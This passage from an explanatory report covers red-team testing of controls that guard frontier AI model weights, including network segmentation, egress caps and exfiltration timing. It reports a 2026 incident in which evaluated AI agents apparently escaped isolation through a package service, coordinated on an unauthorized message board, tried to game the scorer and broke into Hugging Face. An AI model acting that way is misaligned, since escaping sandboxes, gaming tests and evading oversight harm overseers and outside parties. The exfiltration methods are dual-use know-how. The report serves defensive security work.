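An alternative is to build a copy of the whole environment and attack that. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for tampering exercises, with isolated computing clusters, replica training pipelines and representative versions of a model, because an attack on a real training run could ruin it at a cost of millions of dollars. They acknowledge that a copy is less realistic and are not confident that it is realistic enough. Theft exercises seem to need a replica less, since reading a harmless file in the real enclave should not damage anything. A replica also tends to lack the forgotten accounts and hasty exceptions that build up in a working system, which a thief often needs.

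### Who knows, and for how long

The European Commission limits knowledge of a test to the control team, the firm's management body, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority. It reasons that security staff who expect a test will be more alert than usual, which changes the result. At an AI developer, the people who approve requests for weights also need to be unaware of the exercise, or it will reveal little about multi-party authorization.

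The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends a control team that is as small as possible but includes a senior executive and people who know the systems. Its members need to hear quickly about anything the defenders do. Staff of outside providers can join, which matters for a developer that keeps weights in another company's data centers. The ECB expects the team's leader to spend 10 to 30 hours a week on this work during the testing. Before the test starts, the testers give the control team a list of the internet domains, files and equipment they plan to use, so that the team can tell the exercise from a real attack.

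The 12-week minimum comes from regulators' experience with TIBER-EU tests of financial firms, and no comparable experience exists for weight theft. The minimum covers only the active testing. The ECB's planning figures total 60 to 63 weeks when preparation, research on likely attackers and the closing reports are included. A developer may change its systems considerably in that time, so it should record which version the tester attacked.

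Even 12 weeks is short for a patient thief. A tester who stayed under the cap of 400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's example could remove only about 0.8 gigabytes in that time, far less than 10 percent of a one-terabyte file. The tester can show whether the cap works and whether anyone notices a slow leak, but the company has to calculate what would happen over several years.

### When to stop

An exercise should not end just because the defenders detect the tester. The control team can record the detection and let the tester try another route. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) suggests pausing until the defenders relax, or explaining what they saw with a cover story, such as a local penetration test. It warns that testers commonly make the mistake of returning with the same methods after a pause.

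The ECB offers a last resort called "catch-and-release" for tests in which the defenders keep catching the tester near the end. One of its examples is a tester who has broken into the target systems but has not yet tried to take data out. The defenders learn that a test is under way and report each detection to the testers. If the testers confirm that the activity is theirs, the defenders release the blocked account or machine and the attack continues. The company can still test its egress limits, but it can no longer measure how the defenders would respond to a surprise attack.

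Other events should stop the exercise immediately. The ECB's examples include a real attack during the test, a high risk of disrupting important services, and a call to the police by the defenders. For weight theft, the plan should add any copying of real weights and any loss of control over the equipment that receives the stand-in. It should also name the person who can stop the exercise at night, since an intrusion may reach a critical point when most of the control team is asleep.

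A serious flaw may also turn up during the exercise. The ECB lets the control team begin repairs during the test while trying to disturb it as little as possible. If the flaw exposes real weights, the developer should fix it at once, even if this closes the tester's best route. The tester can then get a leg-up past the repaired point, and the developer can still report that the original control failed.

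### Records of every action and alert

The testers should log every action and its time so that the company can compare the log with what the defenders noticed. Under the European Commission's rules, the testers report within four weeks which flags they reached and missed, which methods worked and failed, and which leg-ups they received. The defenders then have until ten weeks after the end of testing to list what they detected at each step of the attack, with the log entries that show it, and to replay the attack with the testers.

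A developer needs to record whether the tester reached each control alone, with a leg-up or not at all, and whether the control held. Otherwise, "the tester did not obtain the weights" could mean that three controls worked, or that one worked and the other two were never tested. The record should also separate prevention from detection. An egress limit that lets the data out but triggers an alarm within a minute has failed as a barrier, though the alarm might still help the defenders stop a long transfer.

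### Choosing the testers

A company's own security staff know its systems and need little extra access, so they can start quickly and the company does not have to show outsiders a route to its weights. But they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the controls, and may hesitate to embarrass them. The European Commission allows internal testers but requires financial firms to use external ones for every third test. A team that mixes the two counts as internal. Internal testers must have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for at least a year, and the firm needs a policy on their conflicts of interest. According to the security company NVISO's *What's new for TIBER-EU?* (2025), the current TIBER-EU framework also recommends adding an experienced outside test manager for a fresh perspective.

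Hired testers bring experience from many other companies. The Commission requires a manager with at least five years of experience in such tests, at least two more testers with two years each, and five references from earlier work. A developer would probably have to add its own requirements, because a team that knows banks well may never have worked on a cluster that runs frontier models. Hired testers also learn sensitive details about the company's defenses, which the Commission treats as a risk the control team must manage.

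Government teams may best imitate the state attackers in RAND's higher security levels. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government fund regular exercises at frontier AI companies, arguing that federal agencies have decades of experience against foreign states and insiders. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into data stores, computing clusters and development systems. Private machine-learning security firms would separately assume various levels of access and try to corrupt a model. This division reflects a shortage of people with both skills, but it also helps with coverage, because the private firms can work even if the intelligence teams fail to get in.

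The proposal is about tampering, so it would need changes to test for theft. A second team would have to start inside the enclave and try to remove stand-in weights. Otherwise, the egress limits would go untested whenever the intelligence team failed to reach them.

Banerjee and Aarne want to begin with one or two volunteer companies, add two or three in the second year, and perhaps make participation mandatory from the third for developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure. They cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure with publicly available tools and found the defenses inadequate. It is a reasonable precedent for the value of surprise but a weaker one for the relationship between the two sides, because much of that exercise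 concerned the government's own networks, while an AI company would be showing an intelligence agency how to reach its most valuable asset. The results would be classified, with only anonymized lessons shared among the companies, so outsiders could not check what a particular developer's exercise had found.

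## Testing segmentation around the weights

Segmentation should leave no route from ordinary staff systems to the weight enclave except those the developer has approved. One approved route might be a gateway machine where researchers log in and ask for access. Others carry software updates into the enclave and send the model's answers out to users. The enclave needs these connections, so the developer can't disconnect it entirely, and the test has to look for routes missing from the approved list.

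A company can be drawn as a map in which each point is a machine or an account, and an arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can gain control of B. Segmentation holds if every path from a staff laptop to the enclave passes through an approved gateway. One extra arrow can break segmentation, even if it is far from the enclave. For example, if a help-desk worker can reset the password of the engineer who manages the enclave's servers, the help desk is on a path to the weights.

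### Network routes and identity routes

Some of these arrows are network routes, where one machine can send traffic to another. Others are identity routes, where an account, key or permission from one part of the company gives someone power in another. Network diagrams show firewalls and address ranges, so they usually leave out identity routes.

Even if a firewall blocks all traffic from office laptops to the enclave, an intruder might get around it through systems that both sides share. If staff use one sign-on system for both email and the enclave, whoever controls it can create an account that the enclave accepts. A build system turns engineers' code into programs that run inside the enclave, so a person who can alter the code can act there without connecting to the enclave. Cluster management software can change settings on thousands of machines at once. A backup puts another copy of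 the weights, or of the keys that decrypt them, on systems that other people may administer.

Microsoft's *Inside the attack chain* (2025) lists AI model files and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) among the things customers keep in its cloud storage, which also holds backups of other systems. A company that lets its backup software read everything in a storage account may therefore be giving it access to the weights. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, a guide from IBM's security testers, describes a similar problem in machine-learning training environments, where an attacker can use the links between components to gain permissions, move between systems and steal models.

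In a real intrusion, attackers used compromised employee accounts to open a network boundary. According to Microsoft's *Storm-2949 turned compromised identity into cloud-wide breach* (2026), a group probably tricked employees at an unnamed organization into approving fraudulent password resets. Some of the captured accounts had powerful roles in the organization's cloud systems, which the group used to rewrite a database server's firewall rules. It took data from the server and then deleted the rules it had changed. It also changed the network settings of storage accounts so that they accepted connections from its own addresses. Network diagrams from the week before and the week after would both have shown the database behind a firewall.

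Permissions stopped the group in some places. It tried to read a store of passwords and keys from a virtual machine it had taken over, but the machine's account lacked the right permission. However, the group had also captured employees' accounts, and one of those employees was listed as an owner of such a store. Through that account, the group read dozens of secrets within four minutes. A tester who tried only the virtual machine might have reported that the secrets were safe.

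### Running the test

The planner first lists the boundaries that should be crossable only by an approved route. At an AI developer, these might include the boundaries between the office network and the research systems, around the contractors' platform, and around the enclave. The tester then tries to cross each boundary from every starting position that isn't already beyond it, using both identity routes and network routes. Any crossing that follows a leg-up should be recorded as assisted.

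For each starting point, the planner records the furthest boundary the tester crossed unaided, how long this took, and whether the defenders noticed and acted. Noticing should mean that a person looked at an alarm and judged it suspicious, since an alarm that nobody reads doesn't hinder a thief, and acting should mean that the defenders removed the tester's access or closed the route. The planner should also record why each unsuccessful attempt failed, because a boundary that withstood three weeks of attempts has passed a much harder test than one the tester had only an afternoon to try.

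The table below gives invented results for a company that allowed 20 working days from each start.

| Start | Furthest boundary crossed | Time taken | Defenders noticed | Defenders acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee laptop | Office network to research systems, through shared sign-on | 6 days | No; an alarm went off on day 4, but nobody read it | No |
| Researcher account | Research systems to weight enclave, through the build system | 9 days | No; there was no alarm | No |
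| Contractor account | None | Not applicable | Yes, on day 2 | Yes; they disabled the account on day 3 |

The laptop result is less reassuring than it looks, because the researcher result shows that there is a way from the research systems to the enclave. A thief who got from a laptop to the research systems in six days, and captured a suitable researcher's account there, might reach the enclave nine days later, after 15 days in all. The tester who started on the laptop spent the remaining 14 days without reaching the enclave, but may just not have found such an account.

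The two successful routes also need different repairs. On the laptop route, an alarm went off two days before the crossing, so a defender who read it promptly could have stopped the tester. The build-system route triggered no alarm, so the company has to close that route or create an alarm for it.

The contractor result is good news about the defenders, but it is weak evidence about the boundary because the tester had less than three days to attack it. The control team should restore the account or supply another, and let the tester use the remaining time.

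### Three published assessments by CISA

Some of the most detailed public evidence on internal network boundaries comes from red-team assessments by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2023) and CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) each cover a critical infrastructure organization, and a CISA advisory from July 2024 covers a civilian federal agency. None of the three was an AI developer. These were full red-team exercises in which the teams started outside the network, but each team got in and then had to cross internal boundaries.

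| Advisory | How the team got in | Boundaries it crossed | How long it went unnoticed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Deceptive emails to staff | Between sites; between the public and private parts of one site's network | The whole assessment, about three months | A request for a one-time code at one target; lack of time at the other |
| July 2024 | An unpatched web server and, separately, a deceptive email | Between Solaris and Windows systems, once it had Windows logins; into a partner organization | Five months, until CISA told the security team | Missing logins, but only for a time |
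| November 2024 | A remote-control program that someone had left on a web server, probably in an earlier security test | From the internet-facing network to the internal one; from Linux to Windows systems; into six sensitive address ranges | Defenders declared an incident a week after acting on a warning from CISA; some access lasted for months | The defenders, for a time; no path to the network of industrial equipment |

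The organization in the February 2023 advisory had strong outer defenses. It ran regular penetration tests, and CISA's team found no easily exploitable weakness across more than three million internet addresses. Inside, one site had separate public and private networks, and only domain controllers, the servers that check logins, could communicate across the boundary. The team took control of those servers and used them to cross. Anyone who controlled the login system could therefore cross the boundary, even though it would have looked tight on an accurate network diagram.

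The team similarly moved between sites through the servers that manage software across the organization, because firewalls let these servers connect to their counterparts at other sites. Some of the weaknesses it used were specific to older Windows systems and may not exist at an AI developer. But a developer also needs central tools to manage thousands of machines, so it could easily have the same kind of route.

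The team's final targets were two specialized systems on separate networks. One required a one-time code as well as a password, which blocked the attempt, although the team had no time left to look for a way around it. The team had a plan for the other that CISA considered viable, but the deadline came before the team could carry it out, so the organization has no evidence that anything would have stopped that attack.

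In the federal agency's case, CISA's team took over an entire enclave of Solaris servers but couldn't enter the Windows network because it had no logins there. If the test had ended at that point, the boundary would have appeared to hold. Instead, the team got into the Windows network with a phishing email, collected logins, and showed that it could have crossed from Solaris. Several Windows service accounts had weak passwords, which an attacker with more time might have guessed. Once the team controlled the Windows network, it reached some of the agency's most sensitive servers and found no noticeable extra protection around them.

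In the November 2024 case, one management server gave the team access to much of what the organization most wanted to protect. It held a key that worked on six sensitive systems in six separate address ranges. The defenders discovered the intrusion from the key's use at unusual times and for unusual durations. To contain a real attack, however, they would have had to shut down the server, interrupting hundreds of systems. A developer might face the same choice if an intruder took over the software that manages its training cluster, so its exercise should cover whether the defenders would be willing to switch it off.

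### What counts as noticing

The defenders in the November case had help, because CISA told the organization about the hole in its web server as soon as the team found it. The defenders then began searching for intruders and, over several weeks, cut the team back to four machines. The team and the organization's contacts for the exercise eventually agreed that the defenders would watch and report without blocking anything. Crossings after then show what the boundaries could stop, but not how the defenders would have responded.

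At the federal agency, system administrators investigated strange traffic for weeks without telling the security team. CISA's testers watched them do it, then reinstalled their tools under a different name and continued. With a single "detected" column, the agency would have to record this as either a success or a failure. Separate columns for detection and response would show that someone had noticed the traffic and that the response had not removed the testers.

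CISA also tests detection directly. After the stealthy part of the February 2023 assessment, the team carried out 13 deliberately noticeable actions, such as creating administrator accounts, and ten drew no reaction. The November 2024 team tried a similar set of actions and found one alarm switched off. The organization switched it on, the team repeated the action, and the alarm worked. A developer could add a day of such tests to the end of a segmentation exercise. If defenders miss the obvious actions as well as the stealthy ones, the cause is more likely to be a disabled alarm or an unread queue than a lack of tools or training.

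Some outcomes remain ambiguous even with good records. In the November case, the team planted its tools on administrators' workstations and hoped that someone would connect one of those workstations to a more sensitive network. The team never received a signal from such a network. CISA could not tell whether the workstations had stayed in place or had moved somewhere from which they could not reach the team. A results table should list this outcome as "not known", because nobody can say whether the team ever tested the boundary.

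CISA's three cases suggest the kinds of routes that testers should try, but they can't provide a success rate for attacks on weight enclaves. Three cases are too few, and CISA published them because they offered lessons to other organizations, which may favor cases where a lot went wrong.

### A model file taken at Microsoft

Public cases in which a red team took a model are harder to find. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, includes one in ATLAS, its public database of attacks on AI systems. In *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a Microsoft red team used a valid account to enter the company's network. The team found the target model's file and the training data it needed, and copied both out. It then used the copied model to work out inputs that would fool the original, and sent them to the live service.

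The case dates from March 2023 or earlier, when AVID (2023), another database of AI vulnerabilities, already had an entry for it. The team wanted to disrupt an internal cloud service, and the earlier summary in *Case Studies Page* makes clear that taking the model was only a step towards that. Neither account gives the boundaries the team crossed, the time it took, the defenders' response or the size of the file, which may have been small enough to copy in seconds.

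The case shows that a valid login was once enough for testers at a large, experienced company to reach a model file and take it. It doesn't indicate how well Microsoft or anyone else protects frontier weights today.

### Counting the routes that remain

A tester needs only one route and has little reason to look for more after finding it. In the February 2023 assessment, CISA's team took over a server with a setting that made it store the login tickets of everyone who connected, which let the team impersonate them. Fifty-two recently active machines had that setting. In the November 2024 case, 42 did, and the team again needed only one. If either organization had fixed only the machine described in the team's account of the attack, the others would have remained vulnerable.

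Two teams that work separately can give a rough idea of how many routes remain. Suppose one team finds four routes, the other finds three, and one route appears on both lists. The other team found one of the first team's four routes, so it may be finding about a quarter of all routes, and its three would then be a quarter of 12. Between them the teams have found six different routes, which leaves about six. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations:

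Estimated total = (routes found by team A × routes found by team B) ÷ routes found by both

The estimate is unreliable with numbers this small. If the teams had found two routes in common instead of one, it would fall from 12 to six. It also tends to be too low, because both teams are likely to find the easiest routes and miss the obscure ones.

In a configuration review, reviewers read the settings directly, including who holds each permission, what each firewall allows and which accounts each system trusts. Software can then trace the paths these settings permit. CISA suggests that defenders consider using red teams' own mapping tools to find users with excessive privileges and misconfigured machines. Such a review could have listed all 52 machines at once. It should also list everyone who can change a firewall rule, since the attackers in Microsoft's 2026 case went through a rule they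 had written themselves.

Reviewers miss routes that aren't recorded in any setting. CISA's team in the November 2024 case found 61 private keys in a shared file system, and the team at the federal agency found a file of administrators' passwords that a former employee had left on an open network drive. In its cloud storage guidance, Microsoft warns that storage accounts don't monitor certain access tokens, so a company may not know that a valid one exists until someone uses it. Design documents can also mislead reviewers. At the federal agency, several firewalls turned out to be misconfigured or switched off.

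A review may also list many paths that would never work in practice. If it lists 200 paths in total, a tester could try 20 at random. If five work, the best estimate is that about 50 of the 200 would, though with a sample that small the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 100. The tester would also learn which of the attempted paths set off an alarm, which a review of permissions can't show. After repairs, the company can repeat the review with little effort and have the tester try a fresh sample.

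Routes through other organizations are especially easy to leave off the list. CISA's team at the federal agency used login arrangements with one partner to reach a machine belonging to another. CISA notes that audits rarely test such routes because of network ownership, legal agreements and vendors' secrecy about their systems. An AI developer that keeps weights in a cloud provider's data centers has the same problem.

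## Testing limits on outgoing data

A thief who can read a model's weights still has to get them out of the developer's network. Egress limits apply at this last stage. Testers can check them more precisely than most controls because the outcome depends largely on file size, connection speed and how quickly the defenders react.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" in its May 2025 announcement, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its longer report on the same protections describes the limits as more experimental than the other new controls, many of which followed established practice at other security-conscious organizations.

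A cap on the rate of outgoing data slows large transfers, and an alarm for unusual bandwidth use lets security systems block the traffic. This works because weights are far larger than most of what thieves take. A list of a million passwords might fill 20 megabytes and take less than three minutes to send at 1 megabit per second. A one-terabyte model would take three months at the same speed.

According to Anthropic, setting the limits also helped it detect and respond to intrusions, because the company had to work out what data was leaving its internal systems. This is plausible, since spotting unusual traffic requires knowing what normal traffic looks like.

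Anthropic expected its cap to become low enough "over time", which implies that it was not yet low enough in May 2025. The company also said it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which are not connected to other networks. A model on such a network couldn't answer customers over the internet, so airgapping would presumably protect only copies that are not in public use.

ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists egress bandwidth limits among ten controls that protect weights. The limits are therefore still in use. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six, so an outsider can't tell whether any caveat concerns the bandwidth limits. The May 2025 account gave no figure for the cap, and ai.rud.is mentions none in the later report.

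According to the August report, protecting weights is getting harder because new computing capacity is coming online at several providers, some with more mature security than others. Every site that holds a copy of the weights needs its own egress limit, so a test at one site is weak evidence about the limit at another.

### How long a theft would take

The time to move a file is its size divided by the rate:

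Transfer time = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters (another word for the weights), each stored in 8 bits, is 8 trillion bits in size, or one terabyte. Sending it out at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table gives the times at lower rates and for thieves who need to move less data.

| Total rate out of the enclave | Full file (1 TB) | A quarter of the file | A tenth of the file |
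|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 9.3 days |

The middle column shows the times if a thief compresses the weights fourfold, which cuts each time to a quarter. The last column follows RAND's advice to treat weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. That advice still looks reasonable, because Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could shrink weights much further than developers do for ordinary use.

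These times depend on the total rate, but a developer may cap each machine separately. If 100 machines in the enclave may each send 1 Mbit/s, a thief who controls all of them can move the full file in 22 hours instead of 93 days. With 1,000 machines, it takes 2.2 hours. An engineer who tests only one machine will find that its cap works and miss the problem. The cap therefore has to cover all data leaving the enclave, for example at a gateway that all the machines share.

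A low cap on total outgoing data conflicts with the developer's business if the same machines also send answers to customers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write that hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of such data centers. If 500 gigabytes of that is outgoing, a cap would have to allow an average of at least 46 Mbit/s to avoid cutting off customers, and that is enough to send a one-terabyte file in two days.

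A developer can deal with this by sending customers' answers through a separate route and setting a much lower cap on all other outgoing data. The planner should still compare the cap on the customer route with the traffic it normally carries. If the developer has set that cap at 1 Gbit/s to allow for growth, but customers use only 46 Mbit/s, the unused capacity is a bigger weakness than the traffic itself, because a thief could use it to take the file in about 2.3 hours without slowing anyone's service.

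### Whether the block comes in time

A limit on outgoing data works if defenders detect and block a transfer before the thief has taken enough of the weights to be useful. The amount lost is the transfer rate multiplied by the time until the block, so testers need to measure both.

Suppose a developer's alarm goes off when more than 50 gigabytes leave for an unfamiliar destination within 24 hours. The tester sends data at four rates, and removing 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the full file, counts as a successful theft. The results below are invented.

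| Rate | Time to alarm | Time to block | Data lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | 45 minutes | 338 GB | Theft succeeded |
| 100 Mbit/s | 67 minutes | 100 minutes | 75 GB | Stopped in time |
| 10 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 13 hours | 59 GB | Stopped in time |
| 1 Mbit/s | No alarm | No block | 100 GB after 9.3 days | Theft succeeded |

The limit fails at both ends of the table. At 1 Gbit/s the alarm went off quickly, but people took another 38 minutes to act on it. The developer could make the block automatic, at the risk of cutting off legitimate transfers. It could also lower the cap to just under 300 Mbit/s, which would keep the loss below 100 gigabytes if the staff need 45 minutes in total.

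At 1 Mbit/s, the transfer moves only 10.8 gigabytes a day, so it never sets off an alarm based on daily volume, and faster staff would make no difference. An alarm set at 50 gigabytes over any 30-day period would go off on the fifth day and leave the defenders more than four days to respond. A developer that tested only a fast transfer would learn that its staff respond slowly, but not that its alarm misses slow transfers.

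A slow thief also gives the defenders more time to notice something else, such as a strange login. Brown and colleagues represent this with a fixed chance of detection each day, *p*, so an intruder goes unnoticed for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At an illustrative 5 percent a day, the chance of staying hidden is less than 1 percent for 93 days, about 30 percent for 23 days, and about 62 percent for 9.3 days. The fourfold compression that cuts 93 days to 23 therefore makes the thief more than 30 times as likely to succeed.

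The model's main weakness is its assumption that the chance of detection stays fixed. An intruder who only leaves a transfer running may be hardest to find after the first few days, once the noisy work of getting in is over. The developer should treat the result as a reason to set low caps on outgoing data, and use measured detection times to judge whether its own alarm works.

### Running the test

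The tester sends random data from inside the enclave to a destination that the control team owns. Random data is harmless if it leaks, and it resembles encrypted weights closely enough that software inspecting outgoing files should treat the two the same. The tester doesn't have to obtain the stand-in weights first, because this test covers only the transfer out of the enclave.

The test has to send a realistic volume of data. A one-gigabyte sample would stay under the 50-gigabyte alarm in the example above at any speed, so the developer would learn nothing about how the defenses handle a theft. Each run should continue until the defenders block it or the destination has received enough data to count as a theft in the exercise.

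Because the control team owns the destination, nobody else receives the data, and the team can count exactly how much arrived. This count is more reliable than the defenders' estimate, which comes from the monitoring under test. The team should use at least two destinations. One could be an address the company has never contacted. The other could be a test account at a cloud provider the company already uses, because a rule that allows traffic to the provider may allow traffic to all of its customers.

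The slowest run should come first, because a fast transfer is likely to put the defenders on guard and help them catch a slow one they might otherwise have missed. At 1 Mbit/s, the slow run takes more than nine days, so the planner has to start it early. The faster runs can follow on separate days, with at least one at night or on a weekend. One run should split the same total rate among many machines to check whether the cap and the alarm count their combined traffic.

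For each run, the control team records when the transfer started, when an alarm went off, when a person judged the transfer suspicious and when the traffic stopped. These times show where the delay arises. If the alarm takes seven minutes and the block takes 45, better detection software can save at most seven minutes.

The control team should also check what the block covers. If the defenders block only the address that received the data, the tester can switch to another address and resume from the same point in the file. Two 60-gigabyte transfers, each stopped in time, then add up to a successful theft. If the defenders instead isolate the machine that sent the data, the tester has to find another machine.

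The same records should include false alarms. If researchers' ordinary work sets off the alarm 40 times a week, staff may take longer to handle each one or raise the threshold to get fewer of them. A developer that reports a good result should therefore say how many legitimate transfers set off the same alarm during the test.

A large transfer can also crowd out customers' traffic. The control team should agree on a maximum rate with the network's operators without revealing the exercise, and it needs a way to stop the transfer at once.

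### Approved exceptions

Nearly every limit on outgoing data has exceptions, because some work requires large transfers. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. The tester should ask for the full list of exceptions and send data through each one, since a thief would prefer a route that already carries large files.

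| Exception | Why it weakens the limit | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | An extra terabyte may look like normal growth | Whether anyone notices added data, and whether the backup site has its own egress limit |
| Copies to partner clouds | A full copy of the weights leaves legitimately | Whether the route accepts only the intended account, and whether it closes afterwards |
| Software downloads | Data mostly comes in, but every download begins with an outgoing request | Whether the download service can pass requests or data to other destinations |

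Backups can be large enough to hide stolen weights. If a developer backs up 40 terabytes each night, one more terabyte adds 2.5 percent, which is probably within the usual variation, so an alarm based on volume is unlikely to catch it. A stricter control would list the files that each backup may contain and reject anything else.

A developer that sells its models through other companies' clouds has to copy the models to those clouds. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists models available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own, and versions for the US government on Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top-secret work. Moving a one-terabyte model to a partner in 2.2 hours requires 1 Gbit/s, a thousand times the rate allowed by a 1 Mbit/s cap, so a developer with such a cap needs to make an exception for the transfer. If someone leaves the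 exception open for a day after the copy finishes, an attacker could use it to send out more than ten further copies. The tester should therefore try the route when no release is under way.

An exception can also remove the evidence that someone used it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had this problem with a different control, its filters for biological weapons content. Between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting exempted its data-labeling contractors' traffic from those filters. The same setting switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so none of that traffic reached review. A tester who uses an exception to an egress limit should check afterwards that the logs show the transfer.

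At OpenAI in 2026, an internal service for downloading software became the way out of an isolated environment, even though software downloads look like the safest of these routes. Computers in isolated environments need software packages, and such a service commonly supplies them by fetching approved packages from outside, so that the computers never contact the internet themselves.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

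In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents in an environment meant to have no direct internet access. Some safeguards were off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI states that the internal package service became the agents' main route to the public internet.

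OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding solutions online. Model weights were not the target. The research organization METR investigated together with Redwood Research, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked, and less in stealing the answers. About 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board that the developers had not authorized, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

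On July 9, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet. The agent then went through the package service, which those controls permitted. Egress testers who tried only a direct connection would have concluded that the isolation held.

OpenAI also had several chances to close the route earlier, as the dates in its report show.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on outgoing access |
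|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the package service, and around that time an internal team saw disallowed internet access | None |
| June 27 | An alarm led staff to agents misusing the service; on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop | None |
| July 4–6 | The service failed late on July 4; over the next two days staff found the intrusion, took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter rules | Closed the known route |
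| July 8 | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service | Open again |
| July 19 | An alarm went off for unusual account activity | None at first |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face and denied outbound access to the affected workloads | Closed |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on others. The June 27 alarm is the clearest example for a planner, because the traffic continued even though the monitoring worked and people investigated. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

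After a repair, testers need time to look for new routes through the same exception, as well as to check that the old one is closed. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. A tester who had only repeated the old method would have declared the problem fixed, but agents found another way through within two days of the rebuild.

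Twelve days passed between the renewed access on July 8 and the block on July 20, long enough to move a one-terabyte file at a steady 7.7 Mbit/s. This calculation is only illustrative, because OpenAI's report doesn't give the capacity of the route, and an agent that could reach the internet would still have had to reach the weights. But if a response takes that long, a cap on outgoing data must be below 7.7 Mbit/s to stop a file of that size from getting out in full. The July 19 alarm concerned the use of accounts, so it isn't evidence that anyone was monitoring the volume of outgoing data.

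Most of this account of the defenses comes from OpenAI alone. METR's and Redwood's investigators worked at the company for a total of six days and concentrated on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. The later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs were outside their scope, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the events were presented, but the details in its report that reflect badly on the company, such as the decision to let the evaluation continue in June, are probably reliable.

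The case also differs from a weight theft in that the attackers were hundreds of AI agents that tried many approaches at once and found previously unknown flaws in the package service. A human intruder might have taken much longer. The incident refutes the assumption that a permitted service is safe because it leads only to approved software, though one incident can't show how often this happens. Anthropic's isolation failed in a simpler way the same year. Anthropic said that in the three incidents it reported in July, the misconfiguration that let its models reach the internet was inside a third party's evaluation environment, which a test of the developer's own network might never have covered.

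Since then, OpenAI has restricted outbound access from its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations and added controls meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits. It also monitors approved connections for unusual volumes and signs of data theft. These measures address the right weakness, but OpenAI has published no test results for them. A useful exercise would send data through each approved connection and measure how long defenders take to respond.

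OpenAI has also set targets for responding to warnings from software that reads the models' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning, and for the most serious warnings it expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. These targets don't apply to network alarms, but they are an example of a fast human response. Even a team that always meets such targets needs a cap on the transfer rate, because in one hour 450 gigabytes can leave at 1 Gbit/s and 45 gigabytes at 100 Mbit/s.

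### What volume limits miss

A network cap has no effect on data that leaves on a physical device. A portable drive that writes 500 megabytes per second can take a full one-terabyte copy in 33 minutes. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the thief is not physically present and can't use a USB drive. A developer can't make that assumption about its own staff or about technicians in a partner's data center.

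The control team can separately test whether someone can take data out on a physical drive. A tester with permission to enter the building connects an ordinary drive to a machine in the enclave and tries to copy random data onto it. The machine should block the drive, and someone should investigate the attempt. If the copy succeeds, the tester can also try to carry the drive out, which tests the site's searches and door checks. Employees with access to the machines are the people most able to remove data this way. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report still excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats the company's protections are meant to stop.

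A third gap is leakage through a model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues explain that someone who controls an inference server could hide parts of the weights in ordinary responses, although checking those responses can greatly slow the theft.

Any practical cap on outgoing data will let small secrets such as encryption keys through. A typical encryption key is 256 bits long and takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send at 1 Mbit/s. A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only its key to decrypt them. During the 2026 incident, agents copied a signing key for OpenAI's package service to an outside site. A signing key lets its holder create logins that the service accepts as genuine. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. A limit on data volume would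 not have detected either event.

A developer can look for such thefts with decoys. Anthropic's May 2025 report mentions honeypots, which are fake systems meant to attract intruders, and OpenAI plans to add similar tripwires. The control team could place a fake decryption key in the enclave and have the tester take it and try to use it. That attempt should set off an alarm, and the exercise would measure the time to that alarm. A company that learns of a stolen key can replace it and re-encrypt its files, which protects every copy except the ones the thief already holds.

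## Testing multi-party authorization

Egress limits slow a thief who can already read the weights. Multi-party authorization acts earlier, by preventing anyone from getting that access alone. A test of this control has to cover people as well as software, because the second person may approve a request they should have refused.

### How the rule works

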